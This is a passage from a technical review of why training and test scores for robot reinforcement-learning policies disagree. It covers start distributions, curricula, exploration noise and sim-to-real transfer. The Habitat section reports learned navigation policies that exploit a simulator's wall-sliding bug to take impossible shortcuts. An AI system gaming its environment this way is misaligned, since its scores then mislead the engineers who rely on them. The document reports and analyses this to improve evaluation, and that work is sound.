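| Better policy, mostly far starts | 10% | 95% | 40% | 45.5% |

The score almost doubles between the first two rows, although the policy is the same. It then drops by 27 points in the third row, even though the new policy does better from both kinds of start. If we change the mix of starts first and the policy second, this drop consists of a 45.5-point loss from the new mix and an 18.5-point gain from the better policy. A test that always starts far from the goal would give 20%, 20% and 40%, correctly showing no change and then an improvement.

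Average return can mislead even when the robot always reaches the goal, because it depends on where the trials start. If a trial lasts 200 steps and each step at the goal earns a reward of 1, a robot that takes 20 steps to reach the goal from a near start and then stays there earns 180. If it takes 120 steps from a far start, it earns 80. Its average return is 155 if three-quarters of the trials start near the goal, and 105 if only a quarter do.

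The same effect appears in the results of *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020). The researchers trained simulated bodies, choosing each joint's starting angle at random from a fraction of its full range. They varied this fraction and did ten runs for each setting. The table gives test returns for the two-legged walker.

| Fraction of joint range in the test | Trained on narrow starts | Trained on the same starts as the test |
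|---|---|---|
| Almost none (the default) | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 0.3 | 644 | 2,359 |
| 0.5 | 199 | 1,793 |
| 1 | 10 | 585 |

The walker trained from narrow starts scores 2,459 on its own training starts, and the one trained from the widest starts scores 585 on its own, so an engineer comparing these scores would prefer the narrowly trained walker. But that walker scores only 10 from the widest starts. Reda and colleagues do not report how the widely trained walker does from the default start, so it is unclear how much of its lower training score comes from harder starts and how much from a less polished gait.

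Training from a wide range of starting positions did not help every walker. When tested from the widest range, the half-cheetah trained on a narrow range scored 2,118, slightly more than the 2,002 scored by the one trained on the widest range. Reda and colleagues suggest that the half-cheetah is so stable on the ground that it soon settles into similar positions wherever it starts.

### Curricula that keep changing the mix

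A curriculum changes the mix of starts or tasks during training, usually to match what the robot can do. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) moved the starts outwards from the goal as the robot improved, and VaPRL later did the same. The training success rate could stay level even as the robot improved, because each improvement led to harder starts. The study therefore judged all its policies with the same fixed measure. In a simple maze, some policies trained without the curriculum had learned to reach the goal from only one side.

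More recent systems choose starts by their current success rate. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) keeps the task fixed and uses the success rate on each sub-task to decide where trials begin. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) introduces *success-guided sampling*, which gives a start with recent success rate p the weight

w = (p + ε)^(κt) × (1 − p + ε)^(κ(1−t))

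Here t is the success rate that the sampling favours, κ controls how strongly it is favoured, and ε is a small number that gives every start some chance of being chosen. The chance of choosing a start is proportional to w^(1/T), with T = 2. With the settings for assembly tasks (t = 0.5, κ = 1 and ε = 0.0001), a start from which the robot succeeds half the time is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one from which it always or never succeeds.

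Success-guided sampling pulls the training score towards the middle. For example, a policy might at first never succeed from 80% of the starts, succeed half the time from 10%, and always succeed from the remaining 10%. Later in training, it might never succeed from 10%, succeed half the time from another 10%, and always succeed from 80%. In trials drawn evenly from all the starts, its success rate would rise from 15% to 85%. Under success-guided sampling, the rate would rise only from about 28% to 72%, so the training curve would make the early policy look better than it is and the later one look worse.

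*Evaluation*, a guide to the curriculum software library Syllabus, concludes that training returns are not a good measure under a curriculum. It recommends regular tests on evenly sampled tasks, preferably ones held back from training. It also warns that if a tester runs many simulations at once and keeps the first ten results to arrive, short trials will be over-represented, and these often score low. A separate test also shows whether the curriculum is worth using, which is far from certain. *Syllabus* (2024), the paper behind the library, found that popular curriculum methods were much less effective outside the environments they were developed for.

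### Practice on states the robot may never meet

Training from a wide set of starting positions leaves less practice time for the states that matter most. In OmniReset's drawer task, the finished policy flips the drawer over and pushes it in without ever gripping it firmly, so the trials that began with the drawer held in the air prepared it for a situation that it avoids. The policy still learned the task, and it would have been hard to know in advance which starts to leave out, since the policy for the leg-twisting task does pick up its part. The wide coverage did require more computing time, and training for the drawer task took about 24 hours on four graphics processors.

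On harder tasks the waste matters much more. *A Balanced Data Diet* compares success-guided sampling to uniform sampling, in which every start is equally likely. The hardest assembly task was to thread a nut onto a bolt through about six and a half turns. With about a million parallel simulations, success-guided sampling succeeded 70% of the time and uniform sampling 6%. On an easier task, inserting a rod into a hole, uniform sampling had no success with 32,000 simulations but reached about 98% with 256,000, the same as success-guided sampling. All methods were tested on new starts from the same wide distribution, so these scores are comparable even though the training mixes differed.

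These results support the objection to uniform sampling, but not a return to a narrow set of starting positions. Success-guided sampling keeps the full wide set and changes only how often each start is used. *AlphaNIST* (2026) applies it to OmniReset's families of starts to train a single policy for 20 assembly tasks.

There is also a theoretical reason to worry more about missing states than about unnecessary ones. In their work on MEDAL, Sharma and colleagues use a result that limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is proportional to a ratio much like the concentrability coefficient, with training starts in place of training data:

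the largest value, over all states s, of ρ*(s) / μ(s)

where ρ*(s) is the best policy's visitation of state s, and μ(s) is the probability that training starts there. If the best policy divides its time evenly among 1% of the states, starting uniformly from all of them gives a ratio of 100. If training never starts from one of the states that the best policy visits, the ratio is infinite. That does not mean the robot must fail, since it may reach the missing state during a trial, but the result no longer guarantees anything. The ideal is to start where a good policy would go. In a tabletop experiment with real resets, Sharma and colleagues found that VaPRL's gradually expanding starts worked better than either the standard starts or uniform ones.

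Some starting positions are of little use to any policy. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a walking exoskeleton to recover from pushes, and notes that purely random starts would include many from which it could not recover. It therefore takes starts from planned standing, walking and turning movements and adds random variation. *Accessibility-Based Clustering for Efficient Learning of Locomotion Skills* (2021) collects a wide range of poses, groups those that are easy to reach from one another, and starts from the centre of each group. This reduces repetition while maintaining coverage.

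On real robots, the wasted effort also includes the human labour of resetting. *Mulligan* (2026) trained one policy on starts spread evenly over the whole range, then tested it 50 times from each of 80 fixed starts. The policy succeeded nearly every time from most of them but failed most of the time from a few combinations of position and angle. Further practice on evenly spread starts would mostly repeat what the robot could already do, so *Mulligan* selects more of the difficult ones. Finding them requires a separate success rate for each start, because an overall average does not show where the failures are.

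## Random exploratory actions that make training scores lower than test scores

With ordinary resets, robots often score lower in training than in testing because random exploratory actions reduce the reward only during training. This is the opposite of what happens with a robot that stops at its goal, which scores higher in training. In cliff walking, a standard textbook example, the effect of exploration can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two algorithms.

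### The shortest path and the safer path

The learner moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step moves the learner one cell up, down, left or right and gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. The trial continues until the learner reaches the goal. The shortest route goes up one cell, right along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps, so its undiscounted return is −13.

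During training, the learner takes the action it currently rates best 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time it picks one of the four actions at random, so each wrong action has a 2.5% chance.

The example compares two algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, they make these updates:

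Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions available in s′, whatever the learner does next. SARSA uses the estimate for a′, the action that the learner actually takes next, which is sometimes a random one. (The name comes from the sequence of state, action, reward, state, action.)

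To see what difference this makes, take a cell beside the cliff that is seven steps from the goal, and suppose that all the estimates are correct for a learner that makes no random moves. Going right is then worth −7, going up or left −9, and going down −113, because the fall costs 100 and the walk from the start costs another 13. Q-learning passes −7 back to the previous cell. SARSA passes back, on average,

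0.925 × (−7) + 0.05 × (−9) + 0.025 × (−113) ≈ −9.75

SARSA's value estimate for this cell is therefore about 2.75 points lower. The difference adds up to roughly 27 points over ten such cells, while a detour along the top row takes only four extra steps. As a result, SARSA learns the detour and Q-learning learns the path along the edge.

### What the falls cost

If a Q-learning agent has learned to follow the edge path, its chance of falling at least once while passing the ten cells is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. It therefore falls an average of 0.22 / 0.78 ≈ 0.29 times per successful crossing, which lowers its return by 29 points. The crossing subtracts another 13 points and the steps before falls about 2, so the training return is about −44.

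This estimate leaves out random steps up or back, as well as the risk at the starting cell, where a random step to the right leads into the cliff. Including both brings the figure to about −50. For SARSA, random moves lengthen the detour from 17 steps to about 19, and the risk at the starting cell lowers the score by nearly 3 more points, to about −22.

| Algorithm and route | Return without random actions | Estimated training return | Level of the textbook's training curve |
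|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, along the edge | −13 | −50 | roughly −50 |
| SARSA, along the top row | −17 | −22 | roughly −25 |

The estimates agree fairly well with the curves, which cover 500 trials. A learner still adjusting its estimates won't follow one route exactly, so a gap of a few points is unsurprising.

An engineer who compared training curves would choose SARSA by a wide margin, even though Q-learning scores 4 points higher when both policies are tested without random actions. Training reward understates the Q-learning policy's test score by about 37 points but the SARSA policy's by only about 5, so the same correction would not work for both.

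The size of the gap depends on how much reward a mistake loses. On another of the textbook's grids, which has a crosswind but no cliff, the shortest route takes 15 steps, and SARSA with the same 10% of random actions averages about 17 steps.

### Which route a robot should take

The SARSA route is clearly better if the robot will keep exploring once it is at work, while the edge route is slightly better if an engineer will freeze the policy and switch off exploration.

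On the edge path, each percentage point of random actions raises the chance of a fall by about 2.5 percentage points, which lowers the return by about 2.6 points. The detour lowers the return by 4 points, so the edge path has the higher return even during training if fewer than about 1.5% of actions are random. If the exploration rate gradually falls to zero, both algorithms end up on the edge path.

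A real robot also has randomness that remains after exploration ends. Wheels slip and motors have play, so a wheeled robot beside a staircase may still occasionally go over the edge. For such a robot, a policy trained to allow for random errors could be the better choice even if it scores a little lower in a noise-free simulator, where this advantage would not show.

### Noise in training and none in testing

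Soft actor-critic builds random exploration into the policy, whose network outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve for each motor. The robot draws each motor's command at random from its curve during training and uses the centre during tests. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) compares both methods on a simulated four-legged ant, where using the centre generally gave a higher return.

However, the centre is not necessarily the best command. Soft actor-critic maximises a combination of reward and randomness (entropy), so during training it gives up some reward to keep its actions varied. In the paper's comparison of algorithms, the researchers switched off exploration noise when testing DDPG and PPO and used the centre for soft actor-critic, but they left the noise on for soft Q-learning, a related method that came out slower and weaker. The noise may explain some of that deficit.

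Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, worked out how much a robot can lose when it trains with noise and then works without it. Let θ stand for the policy's weights, J₀(θ) for its expected return without noise and J_σ(θ) for its expected return with noise of size σ on each of d motor commands. Their first result is

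| J₀(θ) − J_σ(θ) | ≤ L √d σ

L measures how sensitive the return is to small changes in the actions. In an invented example with seven motors, σ = 0.1 and L = 10, any policy's training and test scores differ by at most 2.65.

The second result concerns the choice of policy. Let θ_σ be the best policy with noise and θ₀ the best without it. The loss from training for the wrong condition splits into three parts:

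J₀(θ₀) − J₀(θ_σ) = [J₀(θ₀) − J_σ(θ₀)] + [J_σ(θ₀) − J_σ(θ_σ)] + [J_σ(θ_σ) − J₀(θ_σ)]

The first and last brackets are each at most L√d σ, by the first result. The middle bracket is never positive, because θ_σ is the best policy when the noise is on. The loss is therefore at most 2L√d σ, or 5.3 in the example. Montenegro and colleagues construct a task in which the loss is at least 0.28L√d σ, so a general bound of this form could be at most about seven times smaller.

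The result assumes that the noise averages zero, is independent from one step to the next and does not depend on the state. It also assumes that small changes in an action have only limited effects on the reward and on what happens next. Near a cliff, this last assumption holds only if L is very large, because a tiny change in steering at the edge can lower the reward by 100 points. L can also grow with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The bound is more useful for showing how the loss scales with noise than for predicting a particular robot's score.

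### Choosing how much noise to use

With almost no noise, the bound would be small, but the robot would learn slowly or get stuck with a poor policy. To quantify this trade-off, Montenegro and colleagues also assume that any policy at which learning could stall is nearly as good as the best one. With a fixed amount of noise, halving the permitted error in the noisy score takes up to about 8 times as much data. If the noise must also shrink so that the noise-free score reaches the same accuracy, the factor is about 32 for tasks with smooth dynamics and rewards and 128 for other tasks. They present these figures as proof that a good noise-free policy can be learned, not as guidance for setting the noise.

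They also trained simple policies for the simulated swimmer, hopper and half-cheetah at five noise levels, with variances from 0.01 to 100. The gap between noisy and noise-free scores widened as the noise grew, as the bound suggests. The best noise-free policies came from intermediate noise levels. With noise on the actions, the best variance was 1 for the swimmer and 10 for the other two.

They repeated the experiment with a method that perturbs the policy's weights once per trial instead of perturbing each action. The bound then depends on the number of weights, not the number of motors. This method did better on the swimmer, which has few weights and long trials, and worse on the hopper and half-cheetah.

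Removing exploration noise can change a robot's safety costs as well as its return. A policy that stays within its collision limit while noisy may exceed that limit without noise, or stay needlessly far below it. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the analysis of switching off noise to tasks with cost limits. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), a controller adjusts the weight on safety during training according to the noisy policy's costs. The paper also reports 20 noise-free trials at every checkpoint, because the costs with and without noise "can differ appreciably".

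### Walkers that fail when the noise stops

The bound limits the size of the gap but not its direction, and removing noise can make a policy much worse. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. For each muscle, the network outputs an unbounded bell curve, and a squashing function turns each draw into a command between 0 and 1. They compared three versions of PPO, which differed in whether and how they rewarded the policy for keeping its actions random. They trained each version three times and tested each policy in 30 trials with noise and 30 without.

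| Reward for randomness | Typical spread before squashing | Return with noise | Return without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured before squashing | 2.4 | 13,829 | 899 |
| None | 0.50 | 16,011 | 9,154 |
| Measured after squashing | 0.56 | 15,539 | 5,001 |

Without noise, the first version lost 94% of its return. A trial ends when the pelvis drops too low or tilts too far, so this walker probably fell soon after starting. An engineer who followed the usual advice and tested only without noise would conclude that it had hardly learned to walk, although it walks well with the noise it trained with.

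The squashing function may be part of the reason. For a muscle with a centre of 2 and a spread of 2.4, the noise-free command is 0.98, but the noisy commands average about 0.78. Switching off the noise therefore removes the jitter and makes this muscle pull harder on average. He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The same group saw no such collapse when a simulated dog learned to stand. Four of the five versions of PPO scored slightly higher without noise, and one scored slightly lower. Even the largest change, from 594 to 643, could be partly chance, because each version had only three training runs. One of these dog policies also sent many commands close to their limits, so He and colleagues conclude that extreme commands alone do not cause the failure. Both tasks had many actuators, and the group did not identify what made the walker so dependent on its noise.

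### Robot policies that turn noise into actions

Many recent robot policies generate actions by diffusion or a related method, flow matching. The policy starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a short sequence of motor commands. In flow matching, a network determines the direction of each refinement, and the usual procedure adds no randomness after the initial draw.

This procedure is awkward for PPO, which needs to calculate how probable each action was under the old and new versions of the policy. *ReinFlow* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem by adding noise at every refinement step, so that each step follows a bell curve, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. A small extra network learns how much noise to add. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user discards this network after training and returns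 to the usual noise-free refinement.

*RoboFFT* (2026) also adds noise to flow policies while collecting practice data, but its learning rule does not use the probabilities of the noisy steps. In both methods, the training curve measures performance with a different way of generating actions than the robot can use when deployed, even though the main network is the same.

Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, keep the noise on in their tests. They want robots to continue learning after deployment, so the policy controlling the robot would always have noise. They used a vision-language-action model with 450 million parameters on seven simulated tasks and tested every version with a noise setting of 0.25.

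| How training set the noise | Noise settings in training | Average success with noise at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.25 | 43% |
| Learned by a small network, as in ReinFlow | 0.10 to 0.24 | 25% |
| Adjusted according to novelty and confidence | 0.12, 0.30, 0.36 or 0.42 | 58% |

Each average covers the last five tests from each of three training runs. All three methods ended below the 65% the model scored before this training, so the adjusted noise mainly prevented a larger decline.

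Only the version with fixed noise trained at the noise level used in the tests. The version with learned noise always trained with less, which may explain some of its low score. A robot that kept learning with its own method would also keep that method's noise, so testing each version with its own settings would fit the stated purpose better. Scores at both settings would show how much the choice matters.

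### Scoring learners during practice or in separate trials

Researchers who compare algorithms have to choose between reporting two kinds of score, which Patterson and colleagues call online and offline return. Online return is the reward collected during learning, and offline return is the average return of the current policy in separate trials. Online return resembles the continuing evaluation of Sharma and colleagues, but it also applies to tasks with resets. Patterson and colleagues warn that learning curves for the two returns can look alike although they measure very different things.

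The argument for online scoring is that a learner that has to work while it learns must decide when exploring is worthwhile. It may need to try an unfamiliar action to avoid settling for a poor policy, but each attempt can reduce its reward. Online returns measure how well the learner manages this tradeoff. Offline returns leave out the reward lost to exploration, so an algorithm that fell off the cliff a thousand times during training could still score well if its final policy was good.

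Patterson and colleagues mostly score learners online in their examples. They also give every learner the same number of steps instead of the same number of trials. Otherwise, a learner that spent 9,999 steps exploring in its first trial could appear to learn faster than one that took 100 steps, because it had far more experience by the second trial.

Offline scoring, like deployed evaluation, suits a robot that finishes learning before it starts work. During training, the robot only needs to gather the data that will produce the best final policy, which Patterson and colleagues describe as pure exploration. Online scoring would penalise useful exploration, so an engineer who relied on it might choose too little exploration noise.

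The choice between training and test scores matters less when exploration rates are low, because the two scores are then closer. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of a real cart that learns to balance a pole, notes that its exploration rate was too high to skip separate noise-free runs. But some of those runs began wherever practice had left the cart, and the researchers could do only limited testing after each training episode.

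Patterson and colleagues ask researchers to justify whichever score they choose. Researchers who run separate test trials must also decide whether to keep the exploratory noise on, and that choice strongly affects the score of the walker with 80 muscles.

Researchers running a test may not know how it chooses actions. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines tests of policies that play simple video games. Some testers draw each action from the policy's probabilities, as in training, and others always take the most probable action. According to the paper, the second method creates a new policy, which matches the trained one only if a single action dominates in each state. The paper also warns that test software can be labeled deterministic and still draw a random action at every step, so the only reliable check is to read the code.

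## Robots trained in simulators and tested on real hardware

Moving a robot policy from a simulator to real hardware changes the effects of its actions. Engineers often train and test in the same simulator. According to *RoboLab* (2026), this encourages overfitting to the simulator's quirks. If part of the simulated physics is wrong, a policy can earn reward from the error in both training and testing. The two scores will then agree, and the problem will stay hidden until someone tests the policy on a real robot.

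### Sliding along simulated walls

In 2019 researchers competed in a public contest to steer a simulated robot through scanned buildings in a simulator called Habitat. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether policies that scored higher in that simulator also performed better on a real robot. They trained nine policies in simulation with different sensors and simulator settings. Each policy then controlled a small wheeled robot, LoCoBot, as it drove around cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room, and a simulated copy as it drove through 3D scans of the same room. Each policy was tested three times on each of five routes in each of three obstacle layouts, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones across the nine policies. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated tests take less than a minute.

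A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal. A second measure, SPL (success weighted by path length), is 0 for a failed run. For a successful run, it is the shortest route's length divided by the length of the route taken, so detours lower the score.

To measure how well the simulator predicts reality, the group used what they call the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient, or SRCC. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the real robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

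SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. It is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and near 0 if there is no such relationship. With the contest's settings, the SRCC for success was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but success rates on real robots varied widely.

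One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, and the policies learned to use this to take shortcuts. The software also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so a robot that slid around an obstacle could get credit for a path through it that was shorter than any possible route. The real robot has bump sensors that make it stop on contact.

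Kadian and colleagues then ran the simulated tests with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The simulation matched reality best with both sliding and random error switched off.

| | Contest settings | Sliding and movement error off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

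The group chose these settings using the same nine policies in the table, so the correlation for new policies would probably be somewhat lower. But the change clearly helped in choosing a policy. Under the contest settings, the policy that did best on the real robot had a simulated SPL of 0.81, and two others had 0.80. On the real robot, the three scored 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58. With sliding off, the best policy led the simulated ranking by 0.06.

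Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their own results are less dramatic. The three policies trained with sliding on averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the six trained with it off. Those three also trained without movement errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding. The cardboard boxes also made a fairly simple course. In simulated homes with furniture, switching off sliding lowered the three policies' average from 0.61 to 0.34, a larger drop than the others had, so the three seem to have relied on sliding there.

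### A hand that turned a cube

A simulator can also have too many small errors to correct one at a time. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018) faced this problem at OpenAI when they trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a given orientation. After each success, the hand received a new target, and its score was the number of successes in a row. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop, or 80 seconds without reaching the target.

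The simulator applied forces directly to the finger joints, although tendons move the real ones, and it treated all surfaces as rigid. The group responded with *domain randomisation*, which means training in many versions of the simulator at once. In each trial, the software multiplied masses by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and the damping of the joints by 0.3 to 3. It also added sensor noise and rough imitations of effects that the simulator lacked, such as delays, play in the motors and small random pushes. If ξ stands for one set of these conditions and J_ξ(π) for the expected return of policy π under them, training maximises the average

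J_random(π) = E[ J_ξ(π) ], with ξ drawn at random for each trial

To find out which parts of the randomisation mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies with different parts removed and ran each for ten trials on the real hand.

| Training simulator | Median successes, real hand | Mean successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
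| No random physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No imitated delays, motor play or pushes | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nothing randomised | 0 | 1.1 |

In simulation, the fully randomised policy achieved a median of 50 rotations, the maximum. The policy trained without randomisation could reach the same performance in its own simulator after about 3 years of simulated practice (1.5 hours of computing), compared with 100 years (50 hours of computing) for the randomised one. On the real hand, the policy trained without randomisation failed to complete a single rotation in six of ten trials, even though its training curve looked far better.

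Randomisation makes training harder because the same policy has to work under many conditions. In a fixed simulator, the hand can learn exactly how hard to squeeze a block whose weight and friction never change. If friction varies, that grip will sometimes drop the block, so the policy must learn a safer grip or a way to adjust. This lowers the training score early on but prepares the policy for a real hand whose friction nobody has measured exactly.

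The OpenAI policy apparently did adjust. Its network had a memory, and after the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from that memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. On the real hand, a policy without memory had a median of only 3.5 successes. In the plain simulator, where there was nothing to adjust to, policies with and without memory learned equally well.

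Randomisation does not help with everything missing from a simulator. Some real trials ended when the block's edge caught in a screw hole in the robot's hand, which the simulated hand did not have. Choosing the ranges also took months of manual work. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced *automatic domain randomisation*, in which software widens the ranges whenever the policy does well enough. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) still uses this method to train a cube-turning hand.

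In the 2019 paper, the policy that scored higher in simulation also did worse on the real hand. OpenAI trained two policies for just under 14 days each, one with manually chosen ranges and one with automatic ones. In 500 simulated trials, the first averaged 42.5 successes per trial and the second 40.5. In ten real trials, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3. The simulated test favored the first policy because it used the same manually chosen ranges as that policy's training.

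### Equal scores and equal rankings

A simulator can give inaccurate success rates for robot policies and still identify the best one. The table shows invented success rates for four policies on a real robot and in three simulators.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 60% | 95% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 30% | 94% |
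| D | 20% | 40% | 40% | 92% |
| Average | 45% | 65% | 45% | 94.5% |

Simulator X is 20 points too high for every policy, but it puts them in the right order. Simulator Y has exactly the right average, yet an engineer who relied on it would choose B and lose 20 points. To see why, let b be the simulator's error for a policy. Then

simulated A − simulated B = real A − real B + b(A) − b(B)

If a simulator's error in estimating performance is the same for two policies, it cancels when they are compared. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives an exact version of this relation for learned simulators, in which the difference between the errors for the two policies determines whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

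Simulator Z also ranks the policies correctly, and its scores have a correlation of 1 with the real scores, the same as X's. But A and B are only 2 points apart in Z. With 50 trials per policy, the standard error of each score would be about 3 points, so a test could easily reverse their order. Habitat's success rates had the same weakness under the contest settings.

Researchers often add the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) because the Pearson correlation does not show how serious a ranking mistake is. For each policy, they find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and take the largest gap in real success rate, then average these gaps over all the policies. In the table, X and Z have an MMRV of 0. Y swaps A with B and C with D, and the policies in each pair are 20 points apart, so its MMRV is 0.20. Neither measure shows whether the simulated success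 rates are accurate, which an engineer needs to know when deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use.

A simulator can also score well on both measures by chance when there are few policies. If the simulated and real scores of four policies were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation would be 0.9 or higher 5% of the time. A simulator that ordered three policies at random would get the order right one time in six.

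### Evaluation in reconstructed scenes

Most current manipulation policies learn from real demonstrations, so simulators are used mainly to test them. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER and found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance in more than 1,500 paired evaluations on two robots. SIMPLER uses real photographs as backgrounds, which does not work for the moving wrist cameras that many newer policies rely on.

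*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by rebuilding the whole scene in three dimensions from a few minutes of video. The software represents the room as many small coloured discs, which it can draw from any angle, and a physics engine simulates contacts. The researchers compared four vision-language-action models in six pairs of real and reconstructed scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy in each pair. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 and was at least 0.81 in every scene. A correlation across only four policies is weak evidence by itself, but similar results in six scenes are fairly good evidence.

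LIBERO, a hand-built benchmark that many researchers use for such models, was a much worse predictor of how the same policies performed on the real robot. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, although their real-robot performance ranged from poor to good, as with Simulator Z.

Small differences in light and shadow in the reconstructions disrupted policies that had trained on real images, and the correlation was too low to rank the policies. Jain and colleagues solved this by briefly training each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Too much of this training lowered the correlation again.

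*DREAM* (2026) compares three policies on two tasks in reconstructed scenes. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) uses a larger set of real results, from 752 trials of picking up objects, and reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates. For opening and closing things, the correlation was positive but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

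Some correlations may partly reflect differences between tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlation over 16 combinations of method and task. If one task is easy and another hard in both simulation and reality, this alone raises the correlation, even if simulation results don't predict which method works better on real hardware. The figures in *X2Real* (2026) come from a single policy on many tasks, so they show how well simulation predicts which tasks are hard, but can't show how well it predicts which policy is better. That correlation was 0.96 for general tasks and fell to 0.74 when the researchers added three tasks that needed precision, on which the policy did badly in simulation.

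*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is the broadest comparison, covering three simulators, five policies and nine tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The researchers changed one aspect of the scene at a time and compared how the policies ranked in simulation and in reality. In the table, 1 means the two rankings were the same, 0 means they were unrelated, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other.

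| Simulator | Lighting and image quality | Object layout | Wording of instruction | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

These figures are well below those in most studies that introduce a new simulator. Part of the disagreement may be due to chance, because each real score is based on about 45 trials and has a standard error of up to 7 points. A little extra training in the simulator, with ten demonstrations per task, raised REALM's average to 0.875. With 20, the policies' responses to the different changes became less realistic than with none, similar to the overtraining effect that Jain and colleagues found.

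*MANIGUARD* (2026) compares three policies in four matched settings and counts both successes and violations of safety rules, such as knocking over an object. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. A simulator that ranks policies well by success may therefore be useless for ranking them by safety.

### Evaluation in learned video world models

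A *world model* is a neural network, trained on video, that replaces the physics engine. Given the current camera images and the robot's next movements, it generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to these images, and a person or another network judges from the resulting video whether the task succeeded. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such a model preserved the relative ranking of policies. The model reproduced the arm's movements well, but it was less reliable at predicting how objects respond to being touched.

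In the largest test with real robots, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to simulate a two-armed robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* compares eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Across this and later experiments, the team checked the model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes to a scene would reduce performance most. For one policy, it correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would have the largest effect and extra clutter the smallest.

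Each video lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the results. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Jain and colleagues found similar errors in Ctrl-World, an openly available model, which misranked their four policies with a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.22.

Newer models seem to do better. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877, with 20 real and 50 imagined trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested on the same 90 sessions. In that test, however, the model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions. The policy never had to react to the generated images, so small errors in them could not change its actions.

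Unlike Veo, many world models are too optimistic, especially about weak policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) attributes this to training mainly on successful demonstrations, which leaves the model with little experience of failure. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which uses a conventional simulator as the reference, the earlier models showed objects being picked up after the gripper had missed them. A straight line fitted to their results was

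predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

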